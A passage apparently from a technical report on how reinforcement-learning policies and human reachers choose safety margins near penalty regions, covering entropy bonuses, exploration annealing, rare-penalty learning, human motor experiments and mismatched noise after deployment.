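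Massiani and colleagues then tested whether the extra distance protects a policy against noise it never met in training. They used soft actor-critic, a common training method with an entropy bonus, on two simulated machines. The first was a pendulum that starts upright. Its reward favours leaning at 40°, which its motor is too weak to hold, and leaning 90° or more ends the run with a penalty of 90. A policy therefore has to decide how far to lean before it can no longer recover. The second was Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward and for staying upright, and receives a penalty of 500 for leaving its healthy posture. (The paper's list of settings gives this penalty as 300.)

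The experimenters trained 25 policies without execution noise at each of ten temperatures. In the tests, they added a uniform random disturbance to each policy's most likely action. The table gives the average percentage of runs without a failure. The pendulum's actions range from −2 to 2 and Hopper's from −1 to 1.

| Temperature in training | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to ±0.5 |
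|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 20 | 92 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 92 | 89 | 83 |

At higher temperatures the pendulum stood closer to upright, which earned it less reward but left more room for errors. Most of the protection came from the first small increases in temperature. The highest temperature did slightly worse than a temperature of 0.8 in three of the four tests, so more entropy may not always be safer.

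Hopper's success rates are harder to interpret because a run counted as a success if the robot stayed healthy, even if it went nowhere. At high temperatures, some policies hopped forward slowly. Others stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright, so they kept an excellent margin but failed at the task. The results also varied widely between training runs with the same settings, especially at high temperatures.

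Massiani and colleagues leave the formal link between entropy and robustness to noise for future work. They prove that raising the temperature increases the policy's long-run entropy and that penalties can replace constraints, but not how much noise, or what type, the resulting policy can withstand. A designer who knows $\sigma$ can calculate a step penalty for an agent with Gaussian noise, but must find the temperature by testing because there is no corresponding formula for it.

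### Matching the training to the noise in use

The right training method depends on which randomness will remain after training. *On-Policy Learning* recommends SARSA, which takes exploration into account, for an agent that will keep exploring, and Q-learning for one that will stop. On the cliff, an agent that will keep acting at random on 10 per cent of its steps should train with SARSA at the same rate. Training at 20 per cent may give it too wide a margin, and training at 0.5 per cent would teach it to walk along the edge.

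The most direct way to handle execution noise is to train with the same noise, either on the real machine or by adding measured errors to the simulator. Q-learning then learns the margin that the execution noise requires, with no extra margin for exploration. SARSA learns the same margin if exploration gradually falls to zero.

Engineers call such a gradual reduction annealing. Annealing does not harm the margin if training includes the execution noise. But in a simulator that executes every action exactly, exploration is the only source of error, so annealing removes the margin. If SARSA learns the cliff grid in such a simulator while its exploration rate falls to zero, its final policy follows the edge. A robot that runs this policy but slips in a random direction on 10 per cent of its steps has about a 22 per cent chance of falling on each crossing, the same as the Q-learning agent had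 during training.

The next table, calculated for this report, shows the same problem for a straight edge with $k=1$, $L=100$ and execution noise of $\sigma=1$. The exploration noise is Gaussian and independent of the execution noise. The percentages and odds are crossing rates with exploration off and execution noise on.

| Treatment of exploration noise | Margin if training includes the execution noise | Margin if it does not |
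|---|---|---|
| Learner allows for exploration, kept at σ = 2 | 5.37 (1 in 25 million) | 4.89 (1 in 2 million) |
| Learner allows for exploration, annealed to σ = 0.1 | 2.73 (0.32%) | 0.35 (36%) |
| Learner ignores exploration | 2.72 (0.33%) | 0 (50%) |

The best margin for the noise in use is 2.72. Keeping the exploration noise high makes the margin almost twice as large, so the agent loses about two and a half units of gain on every action. Annealing the exploration noise corrects this if the execution noise was present in training. If it was absent, annealing leaves the agent so close to the penalty region that it crosses the edge on more than a third of its actions.

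If the simulator cannot reproduce the execution noise, exploration noise can replace it, provided that the learning algorithm accounts for the exploration noise and that this noise matches the real errors in size and shape until training ends. In the example, this means Gaussian exploration held at $\sigma=1$. ε-greedy exploration is a poor substitute for a robot's slight, constant tremor, because it usually leaves the action unchanged and occasionally sends it in a completely wrong direction.

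An entropy bonus is a rougher substitute, since no formula connects the temperature to the size of the errors. When robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues advise against the common practice of annealing the temperature, because the margin shrinks as the bonus does. Some versions of soft actor-critic adjust the temperature automatically to hold the policy's entropy at a chosen level, so the margin may change during training without any decision by the designer. The designer would have to fix the temperature, as Massiani and colleagues did, to separate the two effects.

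## Whether learners find the best margin from experience

The formulas for the best margin describe an agent with unlimited experience. A real learner has only a limited number of attempts to find the margin, and the better its margin gets, the less often it incurs the penalty it needs to learn from. With $k=\sigma=1$ and $L=100$, the best margin is 2.72, and an agent at that margin crosses the edge about once in 300 attempts. If the designer raises the penalty until the crossing rate at the best margin is 0.001 per cent, the agent crosses only once in 100,000 attempts.

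Some learners take much longer than others to cross into the penalty region for the first time. Among many learners that each make 300 attempts at a margin of 2.72, about 37 per cent never cross. A learner needs about 900 attempts at that margin for a 95 per cent chance of at least one crossing, and about 300,000 at the lower crossing rate. Until the first crossing, its experience is the same as if there were no penalty, so the evidence favours aiming nearer the edge.

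### Too close at first, then too far

The learner therefore drifts towards the edge, and gets closer before its first crossing if it moves in larger steps. Suppose it starts by aiming 4 units from the edge and moves its aim closer by a fixed step after every attempt until it first crosses. With a step of 0.1 units, the median learner is aiming 1.1 units from the edge at its first crossing, and an agent aiming there crosses on 14 per cent of attempts. With a step of 0.01 units the distance is 2.1, and with 0.001 it is 2.8, close to the best margin. The median learner first crosses after about 1,200 attempts with the smallest step and about 30 with the largest.

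The first penalty can also cause the opposite error, where the learner settles on too large a margin. A learner might choose between margins of 2.72 and 4, record the average reward of each and always use the one with the better record. The smaller margin is better because it loses 3.05 points on average, compared with 4.0 for the larger. But a penalty within the first 77 attempts at the smaller margin makes its record worse than the larger margin's. This happens to about 23 per cent of learners, ignoring the ordinary scatter in their gains. The learner then switches to the larger margin and stops trying the smaller one, so the smaller margin's record never improves.

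Exploration corrects the mistake only slowly. A learner that was penalized on its tenth attempt at the smaller margin would need 68 more attempts there without a crossing to restore that margin's record. If it explores on 10 per cent of its actions and divides those exploratory actions equally among ten aim points, the 68 attempts take about 6,800 actions.

Learners tend to correct margins that are too small. At a margin of 2, the agent loses 4.3 points on average, but half of all learners see no crossing in their first 30 attempts and so overrate that margin. They keep using it and eventually incur the penalty. A learner of this kind is therefore likely to aim too close early in training, while the errors that remain after long training are more likely to be margins that are too large.

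### Rare penalties make noisy gradients

Programs that follow the slope of the average reward, instead of keeping a record for each aim point, have to estimate that slope from experience. One common estimate multiplies the reward $R$ of each attempt by its random error $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat g=\frac{R\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

If attempts that land nearer the edge than intended tend to earn more, the average of $\hat g$ is positive and the program moves the aim towards the edge. At the best margin, the gain contributes 1 to this average and the penalty contributes −1. The penalty's contribution comes entirely from the rare crossings. At a margin of 2.72, each crossing contributes about −300, and the other attempts add nothing to the penalty's part.

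An average of so few large values is unreliable. The table shows how many attempts a learner needs at the best margin to estimate the push with a standard error of 10 per cent, when $k=\sigma=1$. These are original calculations.

| Crossing rate | Penalty | Attempts per crossing | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 297 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 22,300 | 100,000 | 10 million |

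In every row, the learner needs about 100 crossings to learn the margin, so if the crossing rate is ten times lower, learning takes about ten times as long.

Programs usually collect a batch of attempts before each update. At a margin of 2.72, 72 per cent of batches of 100 attempts contain no crossing, and after each of these the program moves the aim one step towards the edge. It moves the aim about two steps back after a batch with one crossing, and further after a batch with several, so the movements cancel on average. Many programs limit the size of an update to keep training stable. If the limit cuts every backward movement to one step, the aim settles at a margin of 2.46, where half of the batches contain a crossing and the agent crosses twice as often as it should.

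In a simulator, the designer can make large errors more common and give each one proportionally less weight. If the designer centres the errors on the edge instead of the aim point, about 300 attempts give as precise an estimate of the crossing rate at a margin of 2.72 as 30,000 ordinary ones. The weights are correct only if the designer knows the true error distribution, including its tail.

### People who aim close to the optimum

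Experiments on people compare learned and calculated margins most directly, because the experimenter can estimate each person's scatter, calculate the best aim and compare it with where the person actually aimed. In the touch-screen task of Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, five people made about 720 scored touches each. At the 500-point penalty, the slope of their actual shift against the best shift ranged from 0.68 to 1.00, where 1 means they shifted as far as the calculated best. Their earnings were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible. In a later study, *Optimal compensation for changes in task-relevant movement variability* (2005), Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues artificially increased people's scatter, and the participants readjusted their aim in fewer than 120 trials.

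People also do well when the uncertain quantity is time. Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, rewarded movements that took a certain length of time and penalised slower ones in some conditions and faster ones in others. Participants compensated almost optimally for both their natural variation and extra variation that the experimenters imposed. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) used a target whose value fell steadily to zero, so people had to trade speed against accuracy. The performance of 13 of their 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal.

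Some of this success depends on the kind of noise. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010) gave nine people a version of the touch-screen task with two overlapping circles. Halfway through each reach, stripes on the screen randomly began to drift left, began to drift right or stayed still. Moving stripes pull the hand along by reflex, and the participants had no time to correct for this. In eight of the nine people, the stripes increased the standard deviation of sideways errors by 57 to 94 per cent and left vertical errors unchanged.

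The eight first made 207 practice reaches with the stripes, aiming at small crosses with no penalty. When the penalty circle appeared, they kept farther from it than they had without the stripes. But they moved their aim by the same distance whether the circle was beside the target or above or below it. Their margin was therefore too small for sideways errors and too large for vertical ones, and it didn't improve over 720 further reaches. They earned 72 per cent of what the best aim would have earned, compared with 97 per cent in the session without moving stripes. The ninth person's hand did not respond to the stripes, and their aim did not change either.

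Hudson and colleagues take this as evidence against hill-climbing, in which a learner changes its aim in small steps according to the rewards it gets. Because the practice reaches carried no penalty, a hill-climber would have started at the centre of the target and then gradually learned a different shift for each direction. The participants seem instead to have estimated the overall size of their errors during practice and calculated an aim from it.

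In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, participants also chose their aim early, and it showed almost no trend over 200 attempts. Across the 15 adults and four versions of the task, the slope of actual against best aim was 0.97. Individual adults still missed their own best aim by 1.1 mm on average, some by staying too close to the penalty and others by staying too far away.

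*Mo' money mo' problems* instead reports that people first aimed too close to the penalty region and moved away with practice, even though their shrinking scatter brought the best aim closer to it. They made 300 movements at a target worth 100 points, partly covered by a 500-point penalty region. The paper suggests that people may have to hit the penalty region before they change their aim, as a learner without an estimate of its own noise would. Earlier studies measured aim only after extensive training, so they could have missed this stage.

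### People who keep the wrong margin

Learners do worse in tasks where the reward rises right up to a sudden loss. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016) asked 15 people to maximize their total score by choosing when to press a button after a signal. The score for a press rose evenly to 100 points at a deadline of 2.3 seconds, but participants did not know the exact deadline. A later press scored nothing and set off an unpleasant alarm. After each trial, participants saw their score and how far from the deadline they had pressed. They made 2,250 attempts over nine days.

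Participants' timing became steadier until the fourth day, but their choice of when to press improved only until the second. On the last day, ten of the 15 were still pressing too early or too late given how much their own timing varied. The slope between people's errors on the first and last days was 0.70, where zero would mean no linear relationship. One participant always aimed close to the deadline, even when their timing varied widely. Another aimed closer as their timing became steadier but stayed too cautious throughout.

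In the eye-movement task of Wolf and colleagues, 120 people each made 300 eye movements with accurate feedback, then 300 more while the computer added random errors to the positions it used for feedback. Participants moved their average landing point only 0.09° farther from the penalty, from 0.84° to 0.93°. The right shift would have been between 0.24° and 0.28°, depending on how one estimates their scatter, so they moved about a third as far as they should have. The instructions said that the computer would use a different method to work out where participants had looked, and some may have blamed the method for the extra errors.

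The type of feedback mattered as well. Wolf and colleagues divided the participants into six groups, who saw either their landing points or their scores, either for each attempt or as a summary of the last 30. People who saw the score of each attempt earned the most and differed least from one another. Yet even with accurate feedback, 47 per cent of their attempts landed closer to the penalty than was optimal and 23 per cent landed too far away. Among the other participants, 30 per cent of attempts landed too close and 36 per cent too far away.

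Summary feedback did not work better, although it shows the spread that determines the best aim. Wolf and colleagues suggest that without immediate feedback, people lose track of where they are aiming. In the groups that received a summary every 30 trials, the attempt after a penalty landed 0.34° closer to the penalty region than the person's usual average. Later attempts returned to that average only gradually, whereas with feedback on each attempt they returned at once. A drifting aim adds to the scatter, so it requires a larger margin than the noise of single movements would. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, showing people their last 50 landing points together did not improve their aim either.

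Children aim too close to the penalty region even in the touch-screen task. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, children aged 6 to 11 aimed farther from the region when the penalty was larger or the region was closer, as adults did, but not far enough. In the hardest condition, 6- and 7-year-olds earned about 40 per cent of their best possible score, while adults earned more than 90 per cent of theirs. Aiming too close lost the children more points than aiming too far away by the same amount would have.

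Competition can shift the aim within a few attempts. Ota, Tanae and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, used the reaching task in which crossing a line scores nothing. People who practised alone still aimed 0.88 cm too close to the line after 8 to 12 blocks of ten attempts. Others stopped farther from the line as soon as they began competing against a computer-controlled opponent. The nine who faced an opponent with the optimal aim later moved closer again and ended 0.56 cm too close. The eight whose opponent became increasingly cautious ended at the optimum on average.

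The last result has a wide margin of error, from 0.59 cm too far to 0.57 cm too close, so it does not show that each person found the best aim. Competition also changes the goal from earning the highest average score to beating an opponent. The cautious opponent may have offset participants' usual tendency to aim too close, without teaching them to calculate better.

### Why the experiments disagree

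Wolpert and Landy think decision theory explains movement under risk well, while Wolf and colleagues see no consensus on whether people can optimise their aim. They disagree partly because some studies judge people by their earnings and others by their aim. The average score hardly changes near the best aim point, so a person can earn almost the maximum while aiming in the wrong place.

In the first calculations, a miss to the right of the 18 mm strip loses 500 extra points, and the person's standard deviation is 4 mm. Aiming at the centre earns 91.4 points on average, and the best shift, 1.6 mm, earns 94.4. A person who makes only 68 per cent of that shift, the fraction given by the lowest slope in the touch-screen experiment, earns 94.1. That is nine tenths of the available improvement, and a few hundred attempts would hardly be enough to tell the score from the optimum.

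The flat peak may also explain why practice helped so little. In the button-pressing task, a person with a standard deviation of 150 ms should aim 288 ms before the deadline, which earns 84.7 points on average. Aiming 50 ms later lowers the average by only 0.8 points, while single scores vary by 15 to 20. The person would need about 4,200 attempts at each aim before the difference in average score was twice its standard error, but the whole experiment had only 2,250 attempts. Ota and colleagues found that participants earned significantly less than they could have on the last day, but a single participant would have had difficulty noticing this from the scores.

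Another explanation is that people cope badly with asymmetric rewards. When Ota and colleagues scored early and late presses equally, the average press was not significantly different from the ideal moment. They also describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2006) in which the same people aimed well when the rewards were symmetric and badly when they were not. The comparison is only limited evidence for this explanation, because people who knew nothing about their own scatter would still aim correctly at the centre when the rewards were symmetric. Adults in the touch-screen task did shift their aim for an unequal loss, so asymmetry alone cannot explain the failures.

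Wolf and colleagues suggest that people may not fully grasp that the penalty was twice the reward. If the two had been equal, the best aim would have been closer to the dividing line and to where people actually aimed. They also suggest that an occasional penalty may reassure people that they are aiming close enough to earn a high reward.

People may also value the points differently from the experimenter. Ota and colleagues fitted each participant's timing by assuming that a score of $x$ has a subjective value of $x^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 2, a score of 80 is worth only 64 per cent as much as a score of 100, so giving up 20 points for safety seems a larger loss than it is. The fitted $\alpha$ was above 1 for eleven of the 15 people on the first day and for seven on the last. However, someone who values points correctly but underestimates the scatter in their own timing would press at the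 same times, and the experiment could not separate these two explanations.

The study of children tested both ideas directly. Children of all ages judged one loss of 5 points to be about equal to five losses of 1 point, and they estimated their chance of hitting circles of various sizes about as well as adults did. Younger children placed numbers on a line less accurately, but this was unrelated to how badly they aimed. Distorted values or probabilities are therefore unlikely to explain why the children aimed too close, unless the judgements people give in words differ from those that guide their movements. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory*, note such a difference between moving and choosing, since people often misjudge probabilities in traditional economic tasks.

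Poor knowledge of one's own noise accounts for more of the results. The participants who reached past drifting stripes learned the size of their errors but not the direction. In an experiment by Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), cited by Ota and colleagues, people similarly assumed that their scatter was circular even after hundreds of attempts with an elongated scatter. Small misjudgements matter in the button-pressing task. If a person's best aim makes 4 per cent of presses late but they think it makes only 3 per cent late, the calculated aim moves 57 ms towards the deadline.

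Late presses reveal this mistake slowly. A person would need about 1,350 attempts to distinguish late-press rates of 4 and 3 per cent with reasonable confidence. In this task, those rates correspond to standard deviations of about 206 and 161 ms, which a person could tell apart from the spread of about 33 presses if the errors are Gaussian. It is therefore plausible that people adjust quickly by estimating their spread, then correct the remaining errors very slowly because those errors show up only in rare penalties and small differences in score.

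### What applies to artificial learners

The flat peak and the scarcity of penalties are properties of the task, so they affect software too. A nearly optimal average reward is weak evidence that a policy keeps the right margin. With $k=\sigma=1$ and $L=100$, a policy that aims 2.2 units from the edge instead of 2.72 loses about 0.5 points more per attempt but crosses the edge four times as often. A designer who cares about crossings therefore has to check the aim itself. Choosing the best of several trained policies by average reward may well select one that met few penalties by luck.

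The human tendency to aim too close to the penalty region does not carry over to programs in the same way. A program is not influenced by dislike of an alarm or a wish to impress an opponent, and it uses the reward function as written unless the training software changes it. Its errors depend on its learning rule and training time. Trial counts are not comparable either. A simulated agent can make millions of attempts, but without an estimate of its noise, it needs many crossings into the penalty region to find a margin that a person chooses after about 200 penalty-free practice reaches.

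A designer can give a program the same advantage by measuring the scatter of its actions somewhere harmless and calculating the margin from it. The standard deviation of 200 Gaussian errors is usually within about 5 per cent of the true value. If the estimate is 5 per cent too low, the program keeps a margin of 2.60 instead of 2.72 and crosses on 0.47 per cent of attempts instead of 0.33 per cent. The average reward falls by only 0.02 points. The margin is too small if large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

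The program should also measure the scatter in each direction separately. Suppose a robot's sideways errors have a standard deviation of 2 and its vertical errors 1, but the program stores a single average of 1.58, as the people in the stripes experiment seem to have done. The robot then stays 4.0 units from every edge. Beside a vertical edge, where the best margin is 4.89, it crosses on 2.2 per cent of attempts, three times the rate at the best margin. Above a horizontal edge, where the best margin is 2.72, it stays 1.3 units too far away on every attempt.

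## Running the policy with more or less noise than it was trained with

Once training ends, a policy keeps the margin it learned even if the noise changes. Worn gears and wet floors add noise, and switching off exploration removes some. In the earlier example, with $k=\sigma=1$, a designer accepted one crossing in a thousand and set a penalty of 297, and the policy kept a margin of 3.09.

The table shows how this policy, and a second one trained at $\sigma=2$ with the same penalty, perform at other noise levels. The figures are original calculations. Average reward is per action, relative to landing exactly on the edge. The last column gives the best average any margin could achieve at that noise level.

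| Noise in training | Noise in use | Margin | Crossing rate | Average reward | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.09 | 0.10% | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.09 | 6.1% | −21.3 | −6.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.71 | 0.21% | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.71 | 1 in 180 million | −5.7 | −3.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.71 | 0 | −5.7 | 0 |

A designer would soon notice that the noise had doubled if someone were still counting crossings or calculating the reward after training. The first policy now crosses into the penalty region about 60 times in 1,000 actions instead of once, and its average reward drops by 18 points.

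Retraining at $\sigma=2$ recovers 15 of the 18 points, but the new policy crosses into the penalty region twice as often as the designer accepts, because the penalty no longer matches the noise. A margin of 6.18 would meet the accepted rate, but its average reward under the same penalty is 0.13 points lower, so comparing average rewards slightly favors the policy that crosses too often. A designer who counts crossings would need about 6,600 actions before the excess over the accepted rate was twice its standard error. Raising the penalty to 594 would restore the accepted rate, and a ramp penalty with $c=999$ would have needed no adjustment.

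The wasted margin in the last row is the hardest to notice, because removing the noise improves both measures an engineer would see in the logs. The second policy's average reward rises from −6.3 to −5.7 and its crossings stop, but the policy now gives up 5.71 points on every action for no benefit.

Much smaller changes in noise also matter. The first policy crosses on 0.25 per cent of actions if $\sigma$ rises by 10 per cent, and on 0.50 per cent if it rises by 20 per cent. Stricter limits make a policy more sensitive to these changes, because the crossing rate depends on a steeper part of the tail.

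### Why an uncertain noise level calls for a larger margin

In the earlier calculation, with $k=\sigma=1$ and $L=100$, a margin one unit too small loses 3.0 points, while one that is one unit too large loses only 0.7. For errors of two units, the losses are 21.4 and 1.7 points. The gap widens because each unit removed from the margin loses more than the one before, while each unit added loses at most $k$.

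This matters when the designer doesn't know $\sigma$ exactly. Suppose that it is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, with a penalty of 297. The best guess is 1, which gives the familiar margin of 3.09. If the noise turns out to be 0.8, that margin loses 0.35 points compared with the best one, and if it turns out to be 1.2, it loses 0.58. A slightly larger margin reduces the bigger loss by more than it adds to the smaller one. The best compromise satisfies the earlier slope condition, averaged over the possible noise levels:

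$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\right]=\frac{k}{L}$$

which gives 3.36. A designer who wants an average crossing rate of 0.1 per cent over the two possibilities needs 3.46.

The rule holds only when the penalty is strong enough. For small uncertainties, the average in this condition exceeds its value at the best guess only if the margin is more than 2.14 standard deviations, which corresponds to a crossing rate below 1.6 per cent. With a weaker penalty, uncertainty about the noise makes the reward-optimal margin smaller. If $L$ is only 10, for instance, the agent crosses often anyway, and the chance of higher noise is partly a reason to give up less reward for protection. If a designer fixes the crossing rate instead of the penalty, uncertainty requires a larger margin whenever the accepted rate is below about 8 per cent.

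In practice, the uncertainty often comes from estimating $\sigma$ from only a few test actions. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on the aim point, the ratio of a new error to the measured standard deviation follows the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. The next table gives the multiple of the measured standard deviation that keeps the average crossing rate at 0.1 per cent across many robots measured in the same way. The last column shows the average rate if the designer uses 3.09 instead.

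| Errors measured | Correct multiple | Crossing rate with 3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.14 | 0.57% |
| 20 | 3.55 | 0.29% |
| 100 | 3.17 | 0.13% |
| Unlimited | 3.09 | 0.10% |

Going from 10 measurements to 100 therefore lets the robot work almost one standard deviation closer to the edge at the same risk. The table accounts only for chance variation in the measurements, not for noise that changes after the test.

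### Switching the noise off after training

The most common change in noise is deliberate. Engineers train a policy with random actions and then run it without them, which is called deterministic deployment. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, work out how much reward this can lose. They consider policies that add random noise, with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, to each of the $d$ numbers that make up an action. If $J_\sigma(\theta)$ is the expected return of a policy with settings $\theta$ and noise on, and $J_0(\theta)$ is the return with noise off, then

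$$\left|J_0(\theta)-J_\sigma(\theta)\right|\le B\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

The constant $B$ limits how much the return can change for each unit of change in the actions. Training finds the settings $\theta_\sigma$ that are best with noise on, and the designer wants to know how they compare with the settings $\theta_0$ that are best with noise off. Turning noise on costs $\theta_0$ at most $B\sigma\sqrt d$. With noise on, $\theta_\sigma$ does at least as well as $\theta_0$, and turning noise off again costs it at most another $B\sigma\sqrt d$. The total loss is therefore at most

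$$J_0(\theta_0)-J_0(\theta_\sigma)\le 2B\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

Montenegro and colleagues also construct a case where the loss is at least $0.28\,B\sigma\sqrt d$, so no general guarantee can shrink faster than linearly with the noise. Under their smoothness conditions, $B$ can grow with the square of the agent's horizon, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 may make the guarantee 100 times weaker.

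A penalty region weakens the guarantee in another way. With the ramp penalty from above, the reward rises at a rate of 1 before the edge and falls at a rate of 999 beyond it. For a single action, $B$ is therefore 999, and with $\sigma=1$ the guarantee allows a loss of 1,998 points. The actual loss is 3.09 points, which equals the width of the unused margin. If a fixed penalty of 297 took effect gradually over a distance of 0.01, the guarantee would allow a loss of about 59,000 points, and if it took effect as a true step, no finite $B$ would exist.

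Execution noise that remains after training can restore the guarantee, because it smooths the step in the average reward. If the robot has an execution noise of 1 and trains with an additional exploration noise of 1, the average reward changes by at most 117.5 points per unit of aim, so switching exploration off can lose at most 235 points. The actual loss is 0.83 points, because the policy keeps a margin of 4.21 instead of 3.09. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the exploration noise approaches zero, but a designer who wants to know the size of the loss would do better to calculate the margin directly.

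Reducing the exploration noise makes learning slower. In the analysis by Montenegro and colleagues, the noise has to shrink in proportion to the loss the designer will tolerate. Halving that loss multiplies the number of trials that guarantees it by 128, or by 32 if the reward and the environment meet extra smoothness conditions. Both figures are upper limits, and the proof assumes that the average return has no poor local optimum where learning could get stuck. Montenegro and colleagues do not offer their formula as a practical way to choose the noise.

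They also tested five noise variances, from 0.01 to 100, on three simulated robots (Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah). Each training run used 200,000 attempts, and they repeated each setting five times. The gap between the scores with noise on and off grew with the variance. The best score with noise off came from an intermediate variance, which was 1 for Swimmer and 10 for the other two robots. When they added the noise to the policy's parameters at the start of each attempt, instead of to every action, the best variances were 10 for Swimmer and 1 for the others. These scores are for movement tasks and do not measure how far any policy stayed from a penalty region.

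### Noise and a limit on crossings

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the analysis to the earlier method of adjusting a penalty multiplier, $\lambda$, until the policy meets a limit. Any change in the crossing rate now counts $\lambda$ times in the combined score of reward and penalty. With several limits, the possible loss from switching the noise off becomes

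$$2\left(1+\sum_i\lambda_i\right)B\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

where $B$ is the largest of the constants for the reward and the limited quantities. In the running example, the multiplier settles at 297, which makes the guarantee 298 times weaker than it would be without the limit. The loss here is in the combined score, so a policy could lose reward, exceed its limit or both.

Near a straight edge, switching exploration off makes the policy too cautious. Suppose the robot again has execution noise and exploration noise of 1 each, and the program enforces a crossing rate of 0.1 per cent during training. The combined standard deviation is 1.41, so the margin settles at 4.37. With exploration off, the robot crosses about once in 160,000 actions and stays 1.28 units farther from the edge than the limit requires. Near a narrow post, the crossing rate can jump above the limit, as in the earlier example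 where removing Gaussian noise lowered the reward. A designer who knows $B$ can guard against this by lowering the limit in training by $B\sigma\sqrt d$.

Montenegro and colleagues also steady multipliers that keep swinging up and down by subtracting a small term, $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2$. This lets them prove a result about the last policy in training instead of an average over all the policies. The multiplier then settles at the excess over the limit divided by $\omega$, so it can be positive only if the policy still exceeds the limit slightly. In the running example, holding the crossing rate at 0.11 per cent would require a multiplier of about 272, and so an $\omega$ of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Montenegro and colleagues suggest setting a slightly stricter limit to cancel the excess.

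The proof assumes that some policy and some multiplier balance each other exactly, both with noise and without it. The earlier example of choosing between a narrow corridor and a detour, where the multiplier kept swinging, doesn't meet this condition if the policy must take the same route every time. Montenegro and colleagues report that the method compared well with existing ones in their own simulated control tasks, particularly with the noise switched off.

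### A test that retrained the policy

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tested how action noise affects a method for reducing falls during training. A separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region and steers it back towards an upright position. They trained HalfCheetah from scratch at each noise level, adding Gaussian noise to every action. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across training runs, with ten runs at each level up to 0.10. The last row comes from a separate stress test.

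| Noise σ | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

A noise of 0.05 made no clear difference. At 0.10, the loss of reward was about four times its standard error, but the increase in falls was only 1.8 times its own, so ten runs leave some doubt about whether the increase is real.

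Each policy learned with the noise it faced, so the experiment tests whether the method still works at that noise level. A policy trained without noise and then run at 0.10 might fall much more often than the retrained one, as in the second row of the first table. Finding out would require running the saved policies at other noise levels without further training. The number of falls during training includes those from before the policy had learned to run, so it isn't the crossing rate of the finished policy.

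The recovery controller did face a mismatch, because it stayed fixed throughout training and could not adapt to the errors in its own actions. Daneshmand and colleagues report that the method collapsed at a noise level of 0.20, where the noise was similar in size to the recovery controller's actions. The main policy may therefore have failed at that level partly because the recovery controller failed.

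In another comparison, the recovery controller was switched off after training. HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, scored about the same without it. Go1, another four-legged robot, had still needed the controller on about 5 per cent of steps late in training. Without it, Go1's average score dropped from 5,384 to 4,800 and the robot fell 0.39 times per run. A safety system can therefore have the opposite effect to exploration noise. It makes errors less harmful during training, so the policy may learn to rely on help that is later missing.

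### Training for noise that may change

The simplest remedy is to measure the noise in use and train with it, adjusting a step penalty in proportion, but the designer then has to repeat the measurement as the machine ages. The designer can also allow for some deterioration in advance. A policy trained for a noise of 1.2 with a penalty of 356 keeps a margin of 3.71 and meets the limit until the noise has risen by 20 per cent. While the noise is still 1, this loses only 0.62 units of ground per action.

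A designer who expects several noise levels can vary the noise between training runs. If the policy has no information about the current noise level, it must use one margin for all of them. The next table compares this with two other remedies at the same penalty of 297.

| Training | Margin at σ = 1 | Crossing rate at σ = 1 | Margin at σ = 2 | Crossing rate at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ is 1 or 2, equally often | 5.21 | 1 in 10 million | 5.21 | 0.46% |
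| σ is 2 one time in ten, otherwise 1 | 3.84 | 0.006% | 3.84 | 2.7% |
| Both levels, with σ as an input | 3.09 | 0.10% | 5.71 | 0.21% |
| σ = 1, with a worst-case push of up to 1 | 3.47 | 0.026% | 3.47 | 4.1% |

The single margin is too wide when the noise is low and too narrow when it is high. The margin also depends on how often each noise level occurs in training. When the higher noise is rare, the policy has a crossing rate of 2.7 per cent at that level because the resulting loss adds little to the overall average. A designer who needs 0.1 per cent at every level would have to measure the crossing rate at each one and set the penalty based on the noisiest.

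Giving the policy the current noise level as an input avoids this compromise. When both levels are equally common, this raises the average reward by about one point per action over the single margin. The crossing rate still doubles at the higher noise level unless the designer also makes the penalty proportional to $\sigma$ or uses a ramp.

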